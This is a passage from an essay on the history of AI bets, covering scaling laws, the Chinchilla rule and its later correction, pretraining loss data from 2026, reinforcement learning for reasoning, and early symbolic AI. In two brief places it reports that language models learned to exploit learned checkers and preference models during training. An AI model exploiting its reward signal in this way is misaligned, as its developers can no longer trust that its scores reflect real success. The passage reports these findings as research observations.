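To earn clear credit, a supporter in 2006 would have had to separate these reasons in advance, perhaps by predicting that layer-by-layer training would become unnecessary but unlabelled data would keep helping wherever it vastly outnumbered the labels. They would also have needed a falsifiable claim, such as that by 2020 a single network pretrained on raw text would beat specially designed models on most standard language tests. GPT would have met that condition two years early. The 2006 paper came closest with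 its remark about Moore's law, but the remark mentioned neither language nor a date, and the limitations the paper listed all concerned the perception of images.

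## Scaling language models and the evidence before GPT-3 and Chinchilla

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million weights in 2018. The company kept much the same design for GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020. It was betting that making models larger would keep improving them, at a time when many researchers expected the gains to run out.

The bet's narrow claim is that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers add weights, data and compute. Loss is the negative of the next-word score used to train GPT, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The bet's broad claim is that scale is enough for general intelligence, without major new ideas. By January 2020 there was good evidence for the narrow claim and very little for the broad one.

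### What experiments showed from 2001 to 2019

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how well programs could choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and their methods were still improving at the largest size. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen cites the study as an early case of one method overtaking another as the data grew. A reader in 2001 could reasonably have concluded that collecting text was a better use of money than refining methods. But each choice had only two or three possible answers, and the study provided no evidence that a single model might learn many tasks.

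Sixteen years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, put numbers on the trend. The group, at the Chinese company Baidu, took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each on larger and larger slices of a dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, and looked for the best model size at every step. The work used about 50 years of graphics-processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law,

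ε(m) = αm^β,

where m is the number of training examples and α and β are constants for the task. For translation β was about −0.128. Ten times as much data therefore multiplied the error by 10^−0.128, or 0.74, and halving the error took about 225 times as much data. Many theorists had expected an exponent of −0.5, which would have made four times as much data enough. The gains were dependable but very expensive.

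Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. They recommended scale as a lower-risk companion to the search for new designs, which they said often depended on "unreliable epiphany". If they were right, a laboratory could make progress with less research taste. Their evidence was limited, however, because each curve covered only a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in data. They expected every curve to flatten once only irreducible error remained, but nobody knew where that would happen.

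OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version set records on seven of eight tests of text prediction without training on any of them, but it was much less impressive at useful work. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with no more than 1 per cent for the smallest version. That result could support either enthusiasm or scepticism about larger models, since accuracy improved fourfold but remained very low.

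### The formulas of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the narrow claim its standard form. The group, mostly at OpenAI, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and fitted three formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

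Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights (excluding those that turn tokens into lists of numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 1.60, or 30 per cent lower, for one with 175 billion.

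Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's shape, such as its width or depth, made little difference within a wide range. The table pairs each piece of evidence with a later bet in the same direction.

| Evidence | Range tested | A later bet | Step beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Up to 1 billion words | Google's 2007 translation models, up to 2 trillion tokens | About 2,000 times the text, on a different task |
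| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 100-fold to 1,000-fold in data; fixed-size translation models of 17 and 48 million weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | About 30 times the weights, with a different design |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 117 million to 1.5 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 117 times the weights |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 768 to 1.5 billion weights; up to 23 billion tokens | GPT-3, 300 billion tokens | 117 times the weights, 13 times the tokens |

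The trend had already held as model size grew by a factor of about two million, and GPT-3 needed it to hold for another factor of 117. That was a long step, but a much better-supported one than backing neural networks for photographs in 1995. Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their formulas would fail. The formulas for compute and data contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion weights, so at least one must break down by that point. They warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was below the estimated limit but close enough to worry a cautious reader.

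The formulas predicted only the loss. No one had a formula for which abilities a model would gain as its loss fell from 2.30 to 1.60.

### GPT-3 and its doubters

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Training it cost an estimated $5 million, and the loss kept falling roughly as forecast. The new result was few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model handles a new case with no change to its weights.

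Gwern was one of the strongest believers in scale, but even he expected less than GPT-3 delivered. He admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had thought further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. Results from several large models at other laboratories had suggested to him that the scaling curves were starting to bend, despite the published formulas. GPT-3 went well past 100 billion with no visible bend. He had the right formulas but trusted them too little, partly because the newer evidence seemed to contradict them.

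*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports that people at first mostly scoffed at the expense of GPT-3. The blogger nostalgebraist called the paper disappointing, citing its plots of few-shot scores against model size. On word meanings, physical common sense and most of the reading tests, the curves were nearly flat by 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 still scored lower on these tests than smaller models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. Some other tests were too noisy to show a trend, while translation and a few reasoning tests looked more promising. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, so nostalgebraist did not dispute the narrow claim that scaling lowers loss.

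An opponent in the same online discussion pointed out that some abilities had appeared late. Arithmetic scores hardly moved until models reached 6.7 billion weights and then rose quickly, so a curve that was flat at 175 billion might also rise in larger models. nostalgebraist re-examined the plots and thought most of the supposed jumps were noise. The opponent also complained that nostalgebraist had never said in advance where performance should level off, and so could call almost any result unsurprising. That criticism was fair, but it also applied to most enthusiasts.

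A year later, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until the model has learned every pattern in the text.
3. A model that had done so would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

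nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. The abilities that matter might depend on the last sliver of loss, which no one could afford to reach. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought prompts were a poor way to measure this. A larger model may score higher because it is better at guessing which task the user has in mind. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well from prompts as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller, did after fine-tuning. Either GPT-3 knew far more than its prompts brought out, or the extra size had added very little.

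Other people doubted that such a model would be worth its cost. One participant in a forum debate asked whether there was a 30 per cent chance that Google was right not to build one for the next five years or so, because better predictions might be worth less than the computing they needed. Another agreed with the figure but said the remaining 70 per cent still justified spending a billion dollars, given the size of the prize. A laboratory could therefore make the bet without being sure of the broad claim.

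### Chinchilla and the division of compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, with the best number of weights growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as many tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per weight.

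Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per weight at the sizes they studied. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore use ten times as many of each.

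To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was about four times the size of the largest model used to derive the rule, so the extrapolation was short. It scored 67.5 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher, and beat it on nearly every other test. Because both models used the same compute, the old advice was hard to defend after this result.

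Under the rule, a model of GPT-3's size needs 20 × 175 billion = 3.5 trillion training tokens, almost 12 times what OpenAI used. Training on that much text would also have taken almost 12 times the compute, so a fairer comparison keeps the compute fixed. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A model with N weights trained on 20N tokens takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. Setting this equal to GPT-3's total gives about 51 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens.

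The Chinchilla formula estimates how much this would have helped:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Those constants were faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted the points badly and implied several times more than 20 tokens per weight, which contradicted the two other methods in the same paper. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366,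 and it supported the 20-to-1 rule.

| | GPT-3 as trained | Same compute, 20 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Estimated loss, published constants | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Estimated loss, corrected constants | 2.01 | 1.99 |

With the corrected constants, a model with a good balance of size and training data could have matched GPT-3's estimated loss using about 60 per cent of the compute. The figure is rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text, not OpenAI's. It suggests that the bad advice wasted something like $2 million of a $5 million run. OpenAI had the proportions wrong but was right to scale up, and the increase in scale was large enough that GPT-3 succeeded anyway.

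The mistake came partly from working with small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to weights the OpenAI group left out of its count, which make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues also blamed OpenAI's training schedule, which was not adjusted to the length of each run and so made short runs look worse than they should. A trend that held over six orders of magnitude in model size could therefore still be misleading for models up to 100 times larger.

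Others had followed the advice by then. Google's PaLM (2022) had 540 billion weights and was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. After Chinchilla, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that PaLM would remain the largest dense Transformer, and the largest models with published sizes since then have used mixture of experts. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained.

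### The supposed wall and the loss data of 2026

Late in 2024, some of the people who had originally bet on scaling said it was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because the supply of internet text was not growing along with computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger and more expensive model, disappointed many users in early 2025. One forum writer argued instead that pretraining still worked, but that a dollar spent on later stages of training bought about 30 times as much improvement.

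Outsiders could not check any of this until November 2026, when OpenAI published its own log-perplexity (another name for loss) figures, measured on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large amount of data, and proposed the predictor's loss as a common measure for safety standards.

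GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across the three models, the geometric average probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. These losses are not comparable with those from 2020, because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

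Pretraining at OpenAI did stall for a time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on perplexity, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception. People cited it as proof that scaling had stopped working, but its loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5, so size was still lowering the loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

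In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never hit a limit. Reports of a slowdown at OpenAI in 2024 were accurate, but the slowdown was not a permanent limit. The data do not show why the loss fell so quickly. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further drop needs a larger multiple of compute. Better methods are one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity all at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and that pace may not last.

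There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the set of test code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures allow for this. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artefact unlikely. As Raschka says, the most useful chart would show loss against training compute, but OpenAI plotted loss against the date. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 relate loss to compute and data, so the new figures do not test them directly. They do show that loss was still falling about six years after Gwern had expected the curves to bend.

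### Whether scale is enough

The broad claim has had a more complicated history, partly because supporters stated it in different ways. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes intelligence as the result of applying simple units and learning algorithms to varied experience at sufficient scale. Richard Sutton had made a related argument for general methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Gwern could also cite a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who decades earlier had extrapolated the price of computing and expected the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. A stricter version of the claim is that next-token prediction alone will produce intelligence if the model is large enough.

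The stricter version fits the recent record badly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in reasoning models with published weights. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did among the best open models (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75). Improvements outside pretraining therefore account for a large share of recent progress, at least in open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

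Jared Kaplan, whose group published the 2020 formulas, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it doesn't capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's chart, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

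nostalgebraist argued something close to this in 2021, but the forecast that went with the argument has failed. nostalgebraist expected larger language models to be useful but banal, no smarter in kind than GPT-2, and thought little would come of their abstract reasoning. (nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of the post when it appeared.) Models that begin with pretraining now do original mathematics. Reinforcement learning is partly responsible, so a defender could say that the forecast was only about text prediction. An enthusiast could reply that reinforcement learning is itself a simple method that improves with scale. Separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would require training ever larger models with pretraining alone, and no leading company has a commercial reason to do that.

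## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models

Since 2024, reinforcement learning has produced much of the improvement in language models' reasoning. Researchers had bet on a different form of it years earlier, expecting an AI system to become generally capable by practising a huge variety of tasks for rewards. Their first attempts disappointed them.

### Early failures and doubts

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which turned about a thousand games and web tasks into practice environments for AI agents. An agent saw a screen's pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the goal was a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly. The company hoped the project would do for general problem solving what ImageNet had done for vision. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, OpenAI's Jack Clark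 (2016) suggested that environments and computation were becoming strategically more important than static datasets.

The agents could learn simple games. One reached a score of +17 at Pong in an hour, on a scale from −21 to 21, at a speed where people managed only −11. Reinforcement learning failed on some browser tasks because the agents could not find the actions that earned rewards, but they learned these tasks by copying recorded human demonstrations. In hindsight, this suggested that agents needed some knowledge of a task before they could learn much from rewards.

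The same month, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). He based the comparison on how much information each supplies. In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that the reward signal provides a few bits for some examples, while predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. He added that this was "not a jab at RL", which his own laboratory also worked on.

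Researchers were also using reinforcement learning to improve machine translation. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, set a record for Chinese to English but warned that the training was unstable. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, examined where such gains came from. Their German-to-English model scored 30.31 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and reinforcement learning raised this to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

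A constant reward cannot teach a model which translations are better, so Choshen and colleagues suspected that training had mainly made the model more confident in words it already favoured. In their simulations, the right word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second choice. In the real model, when the first choice was wrong, the right word was outside the top three about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already nearly right. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later reported evidence against some of these claims under other training settings.

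In 2019, there was good reason to think reinforcement learning was a poor bet for language. But the limit Choshen and colleagues described depended on how good the pretrained model was, and pretrained models soon improved enormously.

### How training on checkable answers works

The method behind today's reasoning models needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead rewards answers that people are predicted to prefer.) DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model called R1-Zero, the company repeated four steps:

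1. Give the model 32 questions and have it write 16 solutions to each.
2. Check every final answer, and reward correct ones. A smaller program also rewards solutions laid out in the required format.
3. Compare each solution's reward with the average for the same question.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.

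The comparison in the third step uses the group-relative advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that question. Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct one would get only 0.58. The method therefore gives rare successes the largest push. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

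An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward from an unfinished solution. This prediction is difficult, and the second network uses a lot of memory. The group average makes that network unnecessary. Both methods limit how far a single training step can change the model.

LeCun's point that reinforcement learning provides little information per sample still applies. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, sampling 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in total. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the whole run provided less than a megabyte of information about correctness. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

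### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford introduced STaR, a simple precursor of this method. A model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would reach it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Trained this way, the model scored 10.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 5.8 per cent when trained to give answers directly. This gain did not clearly justify spending millions of dollars on the method, since the model still failed about nine problems in ten.

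OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual reasoning steps and trained a checker on them. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the checker chose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a checker trained only on final answers. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. After these results, a developer could reasonably have spent a training budget on labelling steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek later rewarded correct final answers and avoided both kinds of learned checker, because models found ways to exploit them in large training runs.

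OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, but published few details of the method. The main evidence was o1's score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 2022 | GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.7% |
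| o1, 2024 | AIME 2024 | 12% (GPT-4o) | 74% |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from training after pretraining. Outsiders could not confirm this in 2024. DeepSeek's result, four months after o1, was easier to interpret because the company described its method and released the model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first training it on human-written solutions. As training continued, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its own work, often using the word "wait". Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam to 86.7 per cent.

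R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 per cent. However, the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have learned from a stronger model.

### Whether training adds ability or only sharpens it

The rise in scores left open how reinforcement learning had changed the models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

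Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt success rate rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each one (1 − 0.98¹²⁸), while the trained model solves only the first.

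Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses are a serious concern with this measure, since 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found a valid solution for five of the six they could judge.

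Training can make a model lose the ability to solve a problem it could sometimes solve before. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct solution, so training rarely reinforces the right approach. Updates from other problems can then eliminate that approach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that these losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved.

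The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues came a month later from Nvidia researchers, who argued in *ProRL* that most experiments had stopped too early and used too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some puzzles the base model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested the same idea on artificial problems designed to need new strategies. A model trained in stages eventually solved every problem in one family of them. These results show that reinforcement learning can add abilities under favourable conditions, but because the puzzles were artificial, it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training.

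For small open models, the evidence from 2026 mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems the starting model always got wrong. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, the result held for just 3.5 per cent of them. A later version of ProRL was among the 20, and its gain in physics at its own length limit came entirely from finishing more often. That does not refute ProRL's original claim, which was strongest for logic puzzles.

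If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's output distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model might work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that such a method, with no further training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, the domain used for the reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, retested the method on harder problems from four years of AIME papers and found no gain over taking the base model's most probable token each time. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35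 per cent on its own.

In an answer of 6,200 tokens, 4 per cent is about 250 choices, and small improvements in many choices can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a solution depends on 10 choices and the base model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so repeated sampling will probably find a solution. With 100 such choices, the odds fall to about 1 in 10³⁰, too low for sampling to find one in practice. If training makes each choice 99 per cent reliable, the model solves the longer problem 37 per cent of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but it had practically no chance of getting them all right in one attempt. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain the answer.

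The longest tasks on which anyone has strong results are in research mathematics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents needed about 88 hours. A month later OpenAI released results on many other open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

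A system that does this seems to do more than retrieve solutions from its base model. But these results can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed and how much came from pretraining, which was improving quickly at OpenAI in the same months. The company has not said how it trained the system. The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether the model had trained on them and got no answer.

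*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This fits most of the evidence. Choshen and colleagues wrote something similar about translation in 2019, but base models are now close to solving far more problems.

### Language pretraining as the missing ingredient

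Shunyu Yao, in *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay written while he was at OpenAI, attributes the long delay to early agents' lack of prior knowledge, which he says language pretraining later supplied. OpenAI had planned to turn the digital world into a set of environments and solve them with clever algorithms. It did well at the video game Dota and controlling a robotic hand, but *The Second Half* says it "never came close to solving computer use or web navigation", and agents trained in one domain could not use their skills in another.

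The failures of 2016 support his view. An agent that cannot read is unlikely to book a flight by trial and error, whereas a language model can already interpret terms such as "departure date". DeepSeek also attributes its results to the potential in its pretrained model, as well as hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Reinforcement learning can succeed without language, as DeepMind showed in 2017 when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself. But Go has simple rules, and a program can easily play millions of games.

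The explanation doesn't fully account for the four years between GPT-3 in 2020 and o1 in 2024. Better base models explain some of that gap, and STaR's low scores show that a weak base model gave training little to build on. Laboratories also had to be willing to pay for very long answers and large training runs. Someone who took STaR seriously in 2022 might have saved about a year, though no experiment published at the time showed how large the later gains would be.

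### How long the bet took and why its test was clear

The bet took almost eight years to settle if measured from Universe to o1, or two and a half if measured from STaR. The longer bet proved right for a different reason than its backers gave. They expected general ability to come from a variety of environments, but it came first from predicting the text in static datasets, which Clark thought were losing importance. His forecast looks better now that laboratories spend heavily on environments for training language models.

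The test was clear partly because a contest answer is either right or wrong. DeepSeek could also compare the same model before and after training, so the gain could not come from a larger network or more pretraining. Others could then repeat the experiment on small models at modest cost. Yue and colleagues, who doubt that the training gives a model new abilities, accept that it makes a single attempt much more likely to succeed. Supporters and sceptics agreed on that narrower claim within months of DeepSeek's paper.

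Researchers have not agreed on how much further reinforcement learning can improve reasoning. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model kept improving over many thousands of steps, but the improvement was log-linear, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the training effort. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that training compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. He argues that the early increases were affordable only because companies started from a very low level.

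For writing and similar tasks, which have no checkable answer, DeepSeek scored responses with a learned model of human preferences. It limited this part of the training to the last 400 steps because longer training risked teaching the language model to exploit the preference model.

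## Large symbolic AI programs and how their failure became clear

Three large programmes in symbolic AI ran for a decade or more without a test as clear as the contest scores used to judge reinforcement learning. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in 1983, and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense for computers, in 1984. All three relied, to different degrees, on the idea that a computer will behave intelligently if it has enough explicit knowledge and can reason with it quickly.

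### The Lighthill report

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that the field had mostly failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and he blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves a problem by search has to consider sequences of choices. With 10 choices at each step, there are a million sequences of 6 steps and a trillion sequences of 12. A computer a million times faster could therefore search only 12 steps ahead in the time the slower one took to search 6.

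With this argument, Lighthill explained why faster machines would not fix the method's problems, which made it stronger than a list of poor results. But it applied mainly to programs that search with little guidance. He accepted that programs did better when programmers built in knowledge of the subject, and symbolic researchers made that their main strategy over the next decade. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start.

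The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. Ten years later the government began funding it again through the Alvey programme, largely out of alarm at Japan's new project. Lighthill's verdict had settled the funding for a decade, but AI's supporters never accepted it. One of his examples was that chess programs played only as well as good club amateurs, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second.

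### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project jointly with private companies and planned for it to last about ten years. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They built computers for logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. For example, given a rule defining grandparents and the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent, the machine infers that Ann is Cara's grandparent. The planners wanted many processors working in parallel to make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 on an ordinary workstation of the time.

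Tärnlund reports in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the machines reached 100 million logical inferences per second, and he ranks the research with the best in the world. That speed met the lower end of the project's target. The engineers also produced new programming languages and trial applications in areas such as legal reasoning. But speed was an odd measure of progress towards intelligent machines, because it shows how fast a computer applies rules and not whether anyone has written useful ones.

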